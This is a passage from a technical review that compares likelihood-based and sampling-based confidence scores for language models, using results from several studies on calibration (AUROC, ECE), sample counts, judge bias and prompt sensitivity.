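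Teacher forcing also recovered answers that sampling missed. In about half of all cases, none of the twenty sampled replies named the secret word. Candidate scoring still chose the right word in 23% to 30% of these cases, compared with 5% for random guessing.

This setting was easy for candidate scoring because the list always contained the right word. Someone auditing a model for an unknown secret would have no such list. The gain in AUROC also doesn't reflect better confidence scoring alone, because the method judged different answers from the ones the oracles wrote.

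### Tuning on five words

The temperature changes the agreement rate, so Torrielli and colleagues also used it to improve calibration. They chose the temperature at which the average agreement rate on a few secret words with known answers came closest to the accuracy on those words. For example, if the oracle is right 22% of the time but its replies agree 40% of the time, a higher temperature makes the replies more varied and lowers the agreement rate.

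The best temperature varied widely between oracles.

| Oracle | ECE at T = 0.7 | ECE at T = 1 | Best ECE | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.097 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.218 | 0.147 | 0.077 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.338 | 0.177 | 0.040 | 1.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.260 | 0.134 | 0.117 | 1.3 |

Torrielli and colleagues conclude that five labelled words are enough for this rule. On Gemma-3-27B, tuning on five words gave an average ECE of 0.124 on the remaining words, compared with 0.135 without tuning. On Qwen3-8B, where a temperature of 1 was already the best setting, the same tuning gave 0.075, slightly worse than no tuning.

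"Five labelled words" also understates the amount of data. Each word has 300 samples, so the rule used 1,500 samples with known answers, and each sample needed twenty replies at every temperature tried. The result does show that the samples can come from only a few different secrets.

On Qwen3.6-27B, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 nearly halved the ECE, but it also lowered the accuracy of the most frequent answer from 22.5% to 17.2% and the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.770.

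For likelihood, the researchers fitted calibration functions such as Platt scaling. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the ECE from 0.258 to 0.018 when they fitted on a random half of the samples and tested on the other half, but both halves contained the same secret words. When they fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten, the ECE fell only from 0.172 to 0.128. For agreement at a temperature of 1, Platt scaling worsened the ECE on unseen words from 0.061 to 0.094. A random split can therefore make recalibration look much better than it will be on new material.

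### Comparisons on ordinary questions

In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) tested an instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters on 500 questions from each of three datasets and 310 from a fourth. They computed a likelihood score from the summed log-probability of the response. To measure agreement, they drew five responses at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the similarity in meaning over all pairs. They also used ten samples to test CoCoA, which multiplies a likelihood-based uncertainty by the disagreement among samples.

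| Dataset | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, similarity | AUROC, CoCoA | ECE, likelihood | ECE, similarity | ECE, CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.147 | 0.134 | 0.167 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (answers in a passage) | 0.836 | 0.758 | 0.844 | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| GSM8K | 0.838 | – | 0.786 | 0.104 | – | 0.081 |
| BoolQ | 0.673 | – | 0.687 | 0.203 | – | 0.160 |

Likelihood ranked answers better than similarity did, as measured by AUROC, on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the two datasets with results for both scores. However, the two scores were tested on different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, 61% of the answers in the likelihood test were right, compared with 51% in the similarity test. On SQuAD, the figures were 89% and 83%. Part of the difference in AUROC could come from these differences in the answers.

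The ECEs are even harder to compare. A summed log-probability is a negative number with no lower limit, so Hobelsberger and colleagues rescaled it within each dataset. They gave the most likely answer a confidence of 1, the least likely 2% a confidence of 0, and the rest values in between. This barely affects the AUROC, because it keeps nearly all the scores in the same order. But it makes an answer's confidence depend on which other questions are in the test. The ECE of 0.147 measures how well this rescaling fit TriviaQA, and is weak evidence about the model's actual probabilities.

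CoCoA had a lower ECE than likelihood on three of the four datasets, although the same rescaling affects its scores. In ranking, it matched likelihood on TriviaQA, did clearly worse on GSM8K, and gained 0.014 and 0.008 on the other two datasets. The smaller gain was on SQuAD, where only about 34 answers were wrong, so it could easily be chance.

The researchers also tested a system that accepts only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 61% to 87%, and the system still answered 53% of the questions. They did not report the same test for likelihood alone. Since likelihood and CoCoA had the same AUROC on this dataset, likelihood might have done about as well without the extra samples.

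A second comparison comes from research on when a small local model should pass a question to a larger one. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters, each on about 1,000 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The likelihood score was the average log-probability of the tokens in the response. The sampling score was the word overlap between two responses, one generated at a temperature of zero and the other at 0.7.

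| Model | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.714 | 0.504 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.594 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.678 | 0.604 |

Answer log-likelihood does better than sampled agreement for all three models, but the measure of agreement is weak. It compares only two responses, which gives a crude estimate, and it relies on word overlap, which makes the estimate worse because responses that choose different options can still share most of their words.

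Another possible cause of Qwen's result is that most questions received the same word-overlap score, for example because the two responses were usually identical. With so many ties, the score could barely rank the questions. That would be consistent with its confidence interval, which stays close to 0.5 (0.490 to 0.517) and is less than half as wide as the interval for likelihood.

Nguyen also measured likelihood on 500 TriviaQA questions per model, where its AUROC was higher, between 0.717 and 0.828. There are no sampling results for those questions, so the two measures cannot be compared on them.

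Combining scores did not help in this study. A simple average of likelihood, word overlap and two other signals lowered the AUROC for Qwen from 0.714 to 0.523. One of the other signals ranked answers worse than chance, so the result is mainly evidence against averaging scores without checking each one first.

### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that favours likelihood. They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, comparing G-NLL, their likelihood score for a single greedy answer, with several kinds of entropy, each computed from ten samples.

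The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SVAMP (elementary mathematics problems). The models answered once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence. The researchers marked the short phrases both by word overlap with the reference answer and by asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They marked the full sentences using only the Llama model.

Discrete semantic entropy, the version that only counts samples, performed best on average among the sampling methods. The table gives average AUROCs over the six models and three datasets.

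| Response | Judge | Greedy likelihood | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | Word overlap | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Short phrase | Language model | 0.720 | 0.709 |
| Full sentence | Language model | 0.617 | 0.606 |
| All settings | Both | 0.721 | 0.707 |

The difference is small but fairly consistent. G-NLL had the highest AUROC in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, response length and judge, and its lead over the best sampling method was statistically significant in five of those 13. All five of its losses involved either the largest instruction-tuned model or full-sentence answers. For full sentences from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama model, G-NLL had an AUROC of 0.562, compared with 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy.

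Aichberger and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature for each dataset on separate questions, which helped make the comparison fair to the sampling methods. G-NLL has no setting to tune. But the test put semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it scores the question as a whole while the judge marked one particular answer. Fadeeva and colleagues found that similarity to the chosen answer worked much better than semantic entropy for one Gemma model. Aichberger and colleagues did not test how often sampled answers agreed with the greedy answer, so their results do not show that likelihood would beat that measure.

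The results also depended on which answer was scored. On TriviaQA, the likelihood of a greedy answer had a clearly higher AUROC than the likelihood of one randomly sampled answer. Beam search, which finds more probable answers than greedy decoding, raised AUROC only slightly more. A study that scores the likelihood of a random sample therefore tests a weaker version of the measure.

### A large win for sampling

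Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, found the opposite for some models. They compared 21 methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The methods included the probability of the whole generated sequence and SelfCheckGPT, which uses a second model to check whether a response is consistent with other samples. The table shows AUROCs on TriviaQA when the models answered without written reasoning.

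| Model | Sequence probability | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 0.796 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.597 | 0.833 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.676 | 0.650 | 0.699 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.847 | 0.736 | 0.753 |

SelfCheckGPT beats sequence probability by 0.18 for the smallest Llama model, which has one billion parameters. The model's small size does not seem to explain this gap, because the gap is even wider for the Llama model with three billion parameters. For Qwen3-4B, sequence probability wins by 0.11.

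The results also conflict with those of Hobelsberger and colleagues, who also used a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on TriviaQA. Their likelihood score had an AUROC of 0.841, while Ou and colleagues report 0.597. Because the models are so similar and the dataset is the same, a gap this large must come mainly from differences in set-up.

### How extra text can ruin a likelihood score

The calibration figures from Ou and colleagues offer a clue. For Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, sequence probability had an ECE of 0.518 and a Brier score of 0.518. For Llama-3.2-1B, both figures were 0.290. This is what happens when the confidence is close to zero for nearly every answer:

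ECE ≈ |accuracy − 0| = accuracy

Brier score ≈ average of (0 − outcome)² = accuracy

The second line holds because an outcome of 0 or 1 equals its own square. The larger Llama model was probably right about 52% of the time, but its responses had sequence probabilities of almost zero.

The name of a person or a city has only a few tokens, so its probability would rarely be that low when the model is right half the time. A long response would better explain the low probability. The length-normalised score for the same model had an ECE of 0.379. If this score was too high throughout, it averaged about 0.52 + 0.38, or 0.90. At a probability of 0.90 per token, the total probability of a response falls below 0.01 after about 44 tokens. The Llama models therefore probably wrote much more than the answer, or continued with other text after it.

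Extra text in a response can hide the difference in log-likelihood between a known answer and a guess. For example, a model might give a name a probability of 0.9 when it knows the answer and 0.3 when it guesses. The log-probabilities are −0.1 and −1.2, a difference of 1.1. If each response also contains 44 other tokens, with a typical probability of 0.92 in one response and 0.88 in the other, those tokens add −3.7 and −5.6 to the totals. That is a difference of 1.9, so the wording of the extra text affects the score more than the answer does.

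Dividing by length does not solve this, because the answer is still only a small part of the average. For Llama-3.2-3B, the length-normalised score had an AUROC of 0.606, almost the same as the unnormalised score's. Comparing the meanings of several responses is less affected, provided the second model can pick out the answer from the rest of the text.

The results for written reasoning are similar. When Qwen3-1.7B answered TriviaQA questions directly, sequence probability scored slightly higher than SelfCheckGPT (0.676 versus 0.650). When the model wrote out its reasoning first, SelfCheckGPT rose to 0.820 and sequence probability only to 0.692. On GSM8K with reasoning, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.907 and sequence probability 0.708. The longer responses gave the samples more chances to diverge, but the probability of the whole sequence depended on every choice of wording in the reasoning.

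A fairer test would compute the likelihood score from the answer tokens alone, as Alves and Vermeersch did with their JSON replies. Even this may not be enough when the model has reasoned in writing first, because the answer's probability is often close to 1 by then.

Near-zero probabilities can also make a score look better than it is. Llama-3.2-1B answered about 4% of the GSM8K questions correctly without reasoning. Its sequence probabilities were again close to zero, which gave an ECE of 0.036, far lower than SelfCheckGPT's 0.226. Ou and colleagues rank the methods by their average performance on seven metrics, including three for calibration. Sequence probability has the second-best rank in the tests without reasoning, behind two scores based on the similarity of samples. It ranks this high partly because it gave almost no confidence to answers that were nearly all wrong.

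### Sample counts and model size

The number of sampled replies varied from two to twenty across these studies. To see how much the number matters, Torrielli and colleagues recomputed the agreement rate from only the first few of their twenty replies.

| Oracle | AUROC with 3 replies | AUROC with 10 | AUROC with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.808 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.735 | 0.797 | 0.812 |
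| Gemma-2-9B | 0.698 | 0.739 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.814 | 0.853 | 0.876 |

Using three responses instead of twenty lowered performance by 0.02 to 0.08. Nguyen's likelihood scores outperformed the sampling scores by 0.06 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, so sampling twenty responses might have closed much of the gap for these two models. More samples alone would have been less likely to close the 0.21 gap for Qwen.

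The ECE depends even more on the number of samples. On Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.240 with three replies to 0.069 with ten and 0.057 with twenty, partly because choosing the most frequent answer from only a few replies inflates the rate.

Model size does not explain the pattern. In the tests by Ou and colleagues, the AUROC of sequence probability was higher for the larger Qwen3 model than for the smaller one (0.847 versus 0.676), but slightly lower for the larger of the two Llama models. In the tests by Aichberger and colleagues, likelihood performed worst relative to sampling on one of the largest models. A trend with size would be hard to detect anyway, because models of different sizes also differ in training and response length.

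### Errors shared by the score and the judge

AUROC depends on which answers the judge marks as correct. In the experiments by Aichberger and colleagues, changing the judge for the same short answers lowered the average AUROC of greedy likelihood from 0.826 to 0.720. Switching from likelihood to semantic entropy changed AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02. AUROCs from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

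Random marking errors are the less serious problem. Suppose half of the answers are right and the judge mislabels a random share e of them. The measured AUROC is then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In Nguyen's study, a language model had to mark between 74% and 97% of the answers, because a simple program could not find the chosen letter. Two judge models disagreed on 13 of 100 answers. If each made independent errors on about 7% of the answers, a true AUROC of 0.75 would appear as 0.715. Such noise lowers all the scores and shrinks the gaps between them, but on average it does not change which score is highest.

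Errors that depend on length can change the order. A common way to mark short answers is the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Aichberger and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its F1 score was above 0.5. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model writes "Capital city is Canberra". Only one of its four words is in the reference, so the F1 score is:

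2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4

Summed log-likelihood tends to be lower for longer answers. If the judge marks a long but correct answer as wrong, the low score matches the judge's label, and the AUROC rises even though the answer contains no factual error. An agreement rate that groups answers by meaning does not get this benefit, because it counts the long and short versions as the same answer.

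A judge biased toward detailed answers can instead make summed likelihood look like a worse measure of confidence than it is. Such a judge will mark long answers as correct more often, but their summed likelihoods are still low.

In the G-NLL experiments, the shared bias seems to have been small. On short-phrase answers, likelihood outscored discrete semantic entropy by 0.019 when word overlap determined correctness and by 0.011 when a language model did. The bias could be larger where answer length varies more. A simple check is to compute the AUROC of answer length alone. If length reaches 0.65 because shorter answers are more often marked correct, a likelihood AUROC of 0.70 adds little.

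The table lists the main AUROCs from the five studies, with the sampling score that each one used and the main reason for caution.

| Study | Test | Sampling score | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, sampling | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrielli and colleagues | Secret words in free text, four oracles | Agreement rate, 20 samples | 0.67–0.91 | 0.72–0.89 | Only 20 different words |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | TriviaQA, one 3B model | Average similarity, 5 samples | 0.84 | 0.79 | The scores judged different answers |
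| Nguyen | MMLU-Pro, three 7–8B models | Word overlap, 2 responses | 0.65–0.71 | 0.50–0.60 | Very weak sampling score |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Three datasets, six models | Discrete semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.72 | 0.71 | Entropy ignores which answer is judged |
| Ou and colleagues | TriviaQA, two Qwen3 models | SelfCheckGPT | 0.68–0.85 | 0.65–0.74 | Only small models |
| Ou and colleagues | TriviaQA, two Llama 3.2 models | SelfCheckGPT | 0.60–0.62 | 0.80–0.83 | Likelihood probably covered much extra text |

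## How the prompt changes the score

Two studies reported very different AUROCs for similar Llama models on TriviaQA, probably because their set-ups differed, and every set-up includes a prompt. In P(a | x), x is every token before the answer, including the question and any instructions, examples, formatting and reasoning. The probability a model gives to "Canberra" as the capital of Australia therefore depends on all the text that comes before the word.

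### What can change around a fixed question

A prompt can change the likelihood of an answer without changing which answer the model favours. For a reply that opens with the answer, the likelihood is a product of two factors:

P(a | x) = P(the reply opens with an answer | x) × P(that answer is a | x)

The first factor depends on format. A chat model might start with "The capital of Australia is" or "The answer is", and any probability it assigns to such openings leaves less for "Canberra" as the first word. The table shows invented figures for a question the model can answer reliably and one where it is guessing.

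| Prompt | Question | Opens with an answer | That answer is a | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | Known | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Question alone | Guessed | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| With a request to be brief | Known | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| With a request to be brief | Guessed | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

If the first factor were the same for every question, it would lower all the scores equally without changing their order. Here it varies, so the guess scores higher than the known answer unless the prompt includes an instruction to answer briefly.

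Length normalisation makes this worse. Only the first token loses probability, and the geometric mean spreads that loss over the whole answer, so short answers are penalised more than long ones. If the first token's probability falls to a tenth of its value, the score of a one-token answer is multiplied by 0.10 and that of a four-token answer by 0.56.

Several other parts of a prompt affect the first factor. Worked examples make a bare answer more likely to come next, although their content and order can also favour particular answers. Listing the options makes other wordings less likely. In a chat format, an answer at the start of the model's turn shares probability with the model's usual openings, including the start of a reasoning block. A system prompt, the standing instruction before the conversation, can specify a format or assign a role.

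The last few characters of the prompt also matter. If the prompt already ends with "The answer is", the model doesn't have to write those words. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) added a space after the final colon of a prompt, and several base models then often ended the text without answering. Their instruction-tuned models handled the extra space.

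### The same answer in three contexts

Most studies that change the prompt also change the answer, so a different score could come from either change. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answer fixed. They gave five instruction-tuned models with seven to nine billion parameters questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU, without answer options, and asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They recorded each guess, its stated confidence and whether it was right, then computed the length-normalised likelihood of the same guess after each of three different texts.

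| Where the score comes from | Mean score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:" in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Question in the user's turn, "Answer:" in the model's | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Original request, then "Guess:" in the model's turn | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 | 0.433 |

These are averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset. In all 20, likelihood ranked answers better when measured after the original request than after the bare question. Stated confidence ranks the same answers better than likelihood measured after the bare question, but worse than likelihood measured after the original request.

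The ECE barely changes, even though the scores go from too low to too high, because the average errors happen to be about the same size. The mean likelihood was below the accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original request.

Recalibration did not transfer between contexts either. An isotonic map fitted to the scores from one context and applied to the scores from the other gave a Brier score of about 0.32 in both directions, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for a map fitted and applied in the same context. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25.

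To find out which part of the prompt was responsible, Kim and Kang added the parts of the original request one at a time.

| Instruction | Mean score after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the question | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Original request without the probability | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
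| Full original request | 0.612 | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement came from asking the model for only a short guess. With that instruction, using "Answer:" or "Guess:" made almost no difference to the ranking. This fits the two-factor account, since the instruction makes the model likely to begin with an answer whatever the question, but Kim and Kang did not measure that likelihood separately.

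Scoring an answer under the prompt that produced it also raised the AUROC. When the researchers repeated the test with answers generated under the short-guess instruction, the AUROC was 0.775 under that instruction, 0.730 under the original request and 0.573 after the bare question.

Greedy decoding explains part of this, because it picks tokens that are probable under the prompt in use. The same model gave different answer strings under the two prompts on 59.5% of questions. On those questions, the answer to the original request scored 0.318 higher than the answer to the short-guess instruction when both were scored under the original request, but 0.121 lower when both were scored under the short-guess instruction. Comparing two answers' likelihoods under a prompt that produced only one of them is therefore biased towards that one.

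The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters. It was weaker in base models, where the AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations, but three of the five base models rarely followed the requested format, so most of their answers had to be dropped. The shift was also small for four of the five instruction-tuned models when they saw lettered options and both prompts asked for a letter. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap in ECE between stated confidence and likelihood still changed by 0.34 on SciQ.

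### Stated confidence in a supplied answer

Stated confidence might avoid these problems, since the model writes a number about the answer as a whole. To test this, Kim and Kang placed either the dataset's reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability.

On average, the models gave the correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than the plausible wrong answer. The correct answer got more confidence in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. The models gave low confidence, 0.18 on average, to absurd answers taken from unrelated questions.

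The models' stated confidence in an answer depended more on its wording than on whether it was correct. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative. They gave the plausible wrong answer 0.019 more confidence than that alternative. The main form is usually closer to what the model would have written itself, so stated confidence may partly measure familiarity. On questions the models got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer about as much confidence as the reference answer.

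### Rephrasing the instruction

Kim and Kang compared prompts that ask for different things. Smaller changes to the prompt have smaller effects, judging by *Calibration Is Not Enough*, by Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026). They tested ten wordings of an instruction to answer briefly and seven wordings of a prompt asking the model to state its confidence. The tests covered four sets of factual questions and nine models, from OLMo models with seven billion parameters to GPT-4o.

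Their robustness measure takes the standard deviation of an answer's confidence across prompts, averages it over questions and subtracts it from 1. Stated confidence was the least robust. P(True) and length-normalised likelihood did better, and Platt-scaled likelihood did better still. For one answer by GPT-4o about a children's television series, the ranges were:

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
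| Stated confidence | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| P(True) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Likelihood after Platt scaling | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the confidence prompts varied much more than the answer prompts. All ten answer prompts required a short answer, so the opening of the model's response probably changed little. Some confidence prompts required a number from 0 to 1, and others a phrase such as "Almost certain".

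Platt scaling looks robust here because it compresses the scores into a narrow range. A method that gave every answer 0.5 would be perfectly robust. Xia and colleagues therefore also measure sensitivity, which is whether answers with different meanings get different scores. Only likelihood and P(True) did better than random numbers on this measure. Likelihood also changed with details that should not matter, such as punctuation in the answer.

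### Phrases in the reasoning

When a model reasons first, its reasoning trace becomes part of the text before the answer. The trace's conclusion affects the answer's likelihood most, but its phrasing may also affect it. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, appended "So, the answer is" to the traces of nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and computed the candidate-normalised likelihood of the chosen option. They then fitted a regression that predicts this confidence from how often each phrase of one to five words appears in the trace.

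For a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, words such as "looking" and "option" and a phrase built around "wait" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "make mistake" were associated with lower confidence. But "looking" and "option" had zero weight in a matching regression for accuracy, so they did not help predict whether the answer was right.

A phrase could be associated with high confidence only because certain questions produce both. Ozaki and colleagues therefore told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in a separate run told it to use them. Avoiding them lowered the ECE for seven of the nine models, but using them also lowered it for five, which would be unexpected if the phrases caused overconfidence. The instructions also changed the answers. The paper claims that suppressing the phrases has no downside, but the accuracy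 of a distilled Llama model fell from 62% to 25%. The regression is good evidence that confidence tracks superficial wording, but the intervention doesn't establish that removing the wording fixes the calibration.

### When likelihood and generation disagree about accuracy

The prompt and the scoring method together can also change which answer counts as the model's choice. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and scored eight open-weight models in two ways, by taking the option with the highest likelihood and by extracting a letter from a generated reply. The table gives the accuracy of four models on the 30,000-question RedSage-Bench and on a 100-question computer security test from MMLU.

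| Model | RedSage-Bench, likelihood | RedSage-Bench, generation | MMLU security, likelihood | MMLU security, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6% | 45.7% | 66% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2% | 85.9% | 80% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8% | 85.1% | 82% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7% | 25.5% | 49% | 36% |

On RedSage-Bench, the median gap for the eight models was only 2.8 percentage points, but Gemma-4 and Qwen3.6 had large gaps in opposite directions. Berriche and colleagues do not isolate the causes, though other parts of their audit suggest some.

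Gemma-4 could probably identify many correct answers that it failed to write in a usable form. On another benchmark, whose prompt asked for replies in the form "ANSWER: X", it copied the placeholder X in 404 of 500 replies. Likelihood scoring avoids this failure because the scoring program supplies the answer letters.

Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, but likelihood scoring measures the probability of the answer letter before any reasoning. The generated reply includes the reasoning if the software lets it finish. The benchmark's original rule stopped generation at the first line break, so Qwen3.6 produced no answers and scored 0%. The 85.9% score comes from a run without that rule.

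These explanations don't mean that the gap always runs in the same direction for a given model. Qwen3.6 did better by likelihood on the MMLU questions. Agreement between the two methods also doesn't show that both work. Both methods gave GPT-OSS a score on RedSage-Bench close to the 25% expected from guessing, but it answered 86% of the questions correctly on another benchmark in the audit.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, produced a similar failure. Qwen3-14B answered 77.2% of 1,000 MMLU questions correctly when it generated its answers in a chat format. On the same questions, its accuracy was 75.8% when the program compared likelihoods after a plain five-example prompt, but 21.1% when the program compared the likelihoods of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply. The gap between generation and first-position scoring was 56 points for this model, 12.6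 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no standard correction would work for all three.

Scores based on generated replies also depend on the length limit and the rule for extracting the answer. In Verma's tests of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, raising the limit from 8 tokens to 1,024 increased accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%. Three rules for finding the final number, applied to the same replies, gave accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%.

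### Whether likelihoods are steadier than replies

*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of university-level mathematics, gives the usual reasons for ranking options by likelihood. There is no reply to misread, the same prompt gives the same score every time, and the order and phrasing of the options should matter less. The first two advantages are real, but neither prevents the score from changing when the prompt changes.

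In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared the probabilities that models assign to text with the models' replies to questions about language. The replies were generally worse evidence of what a model had learned, and they matched the probabilities less well the more the question differed from next-word prediction. A model can therefore answer a question about grammar incorrectly even though its probabilities favour grammatical sentences.

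In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) found that comparing the log-probabilities of a plausible and an implausible sentence was a more reliable measure of plausibility than asking the model directly. This held for both base and instruction-tuned models.

Two other papers support the opposite conclusion. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable letter at the first position with the answer that instruction-tuned models then wrote. The two often differed, and the first-token choice was more sensitive to the prompt's format and more biased towards particular options. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were also generally more accurate on MMLU.

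If the model would reply "My answer is C", most of the probability at the first position goes to "My", which leaves little for the answer letters. Some of the probability on "A" may also come from sentences that begin with the word "A". If the model would refuse, which is more likely on sensitive topics, the most probable letter doesn't correspond to any answer it would give.

The two sides measured different things. Hu and Levy, and Kauf and colleagues, scored ordinary text, where the model has no instruction to follow and no reply to begin. The later papers scored an answer letter at a position where the model might not write one. *My Answer is C* explicitly leaves open how well the likelihoods of complete answers would perform.

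Bondielli and colleagues tested both kinds of likelihood. They turned 88,910 multiple-choice questions into sets of statements, one for each option, and checked whether a model gave the true statement the highest length-normalised likelihood. Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, this accuracy rose slowly with size and hardly changed with instruction tuning. Accuracy on prompted answers was lower than this in small models but far higher in large ones, and it varied much more between models. In a control with 51 models, they scored each option by its likelihood after the question and the full list of options. Accuracy then improved with size about as fast as it did for prompted answers.

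Statement likelihood varies less from model to model, but in large models it is less accurate. The likelihoods of the top two statements were usually almost equal, so statement likelihood would give little basis for a confidence score. The study used only one wording for each statement, so it doesn't show how much rephrasing a statement would change its score.

In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) changed the prompt by assigning Llama 3.1 8B different personas, such as "You are a migrant", and gave it 1,800 MMLU questions. Accuracy varied less between personas when they chose the letter by likelihood (an average standard deviation of 0.013) than when they used generated replies (0.020). Both figures are small, and the test covers one model and one mild kind of change. Likelihood moved far more in Kim and Kang's experiment, where the instruction itself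 changed. The evidence supports likelihood as the steadier measure only when every prompt leads the model to put its answer where the program looks for it.

### What the same changes do to sampling

An agreement rate also depends on the prompt, but the probability a model assigns to opening words such as "The answer is" doesn't lower it. In the example at the start of this section, the known answer would have an agreement rate near 0.95 with or without the request for brevity.

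Prompt changes that alter the answer itself still matter. Verma put the same five worked examples in five different orders before 1,000 MMLU questions, and the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's greedy answers ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. For the greedy answers to change this much, the model's answer probabilities must also have differed between orders. Kim and Kang's finding that 59.5% of questions had different answer strings is similar evidence, although some of those strings differ only in wording.

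None of these studies measured how much agreement rates change with the prompt. Kim and Kang used greedy decoding, and Xia and colleagues left out sampling methods because their own metrics already compare several responses. It is therefore unclear whether agreement is more or less sensitive to the prompt than likelihood is when measured in a suitable format.

The agreement rate also depends on how the program treats replies with no recognisable answer. Suppose 12 of 20 replies contain a recognisable answer and 9 of those name Canberra. The rate is 0.75 if the program drops the other eight replies and 0.45 if it keeps them in the total. Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in accuracy scores. On one task, only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies were readable, and both were correct, so its accuracy was 100% or 0.2%, depending on whether the unreadable replies were counted.

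### Choosing prompts and reporting the spread

If the score will decide whether to act on a model's answer, the likelihood should be computed with the prompt that produced the answer, including the chat format and all the text before the answer. Kim and Kang recommend this, and their results imply that any threshold or calibration map should also be based on scores from that prompt.

Verma suggests inspecting a small sample by hand before a full run to check that the answer belongs in the position the program scores. Another quick check is to add up the likelihoods of the listed options, which should total close to 1.

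To describe a model in general rather than one deployed system, it helps to average over several templates, so that the result depends less on an arbitrary choice. The templates should all lead the model to answer in the same position. Suppose an answer has likelihoods of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.05 under three templates, for a mean of 0.60. If the model writes a sentence before its answer under the third template, the mean is low mostly because of formatting. Researchers should choose the templates before seeing which answers are right, so that they don't pick the ones that give the best result.

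*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026), which is about choosing between language models for each question, follows this approach. It fixes three equivalent templates in advance and repeats the whole analysis with each. A hierarchical bootstrap then repeatedly resamples both the questions and the templates and recomputes the result, so the final interval includes the uncertainty from both. With only three templates, the estimate of the uncertainty due to the prompt is still rough.

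Sampling can average over templates without extra replies, for instance by drawing five under each of four templates instead of twenty under one. But five replies per template are too few to measure how much the score varies between templates. At an agreement rate of 0.7, each template's estimate would have a standard error of 0.20, which could hide a real difference or create a false one. Likelihoods have no sampling error, so they are much better suited to measuring how far a change of prompt moves the score.

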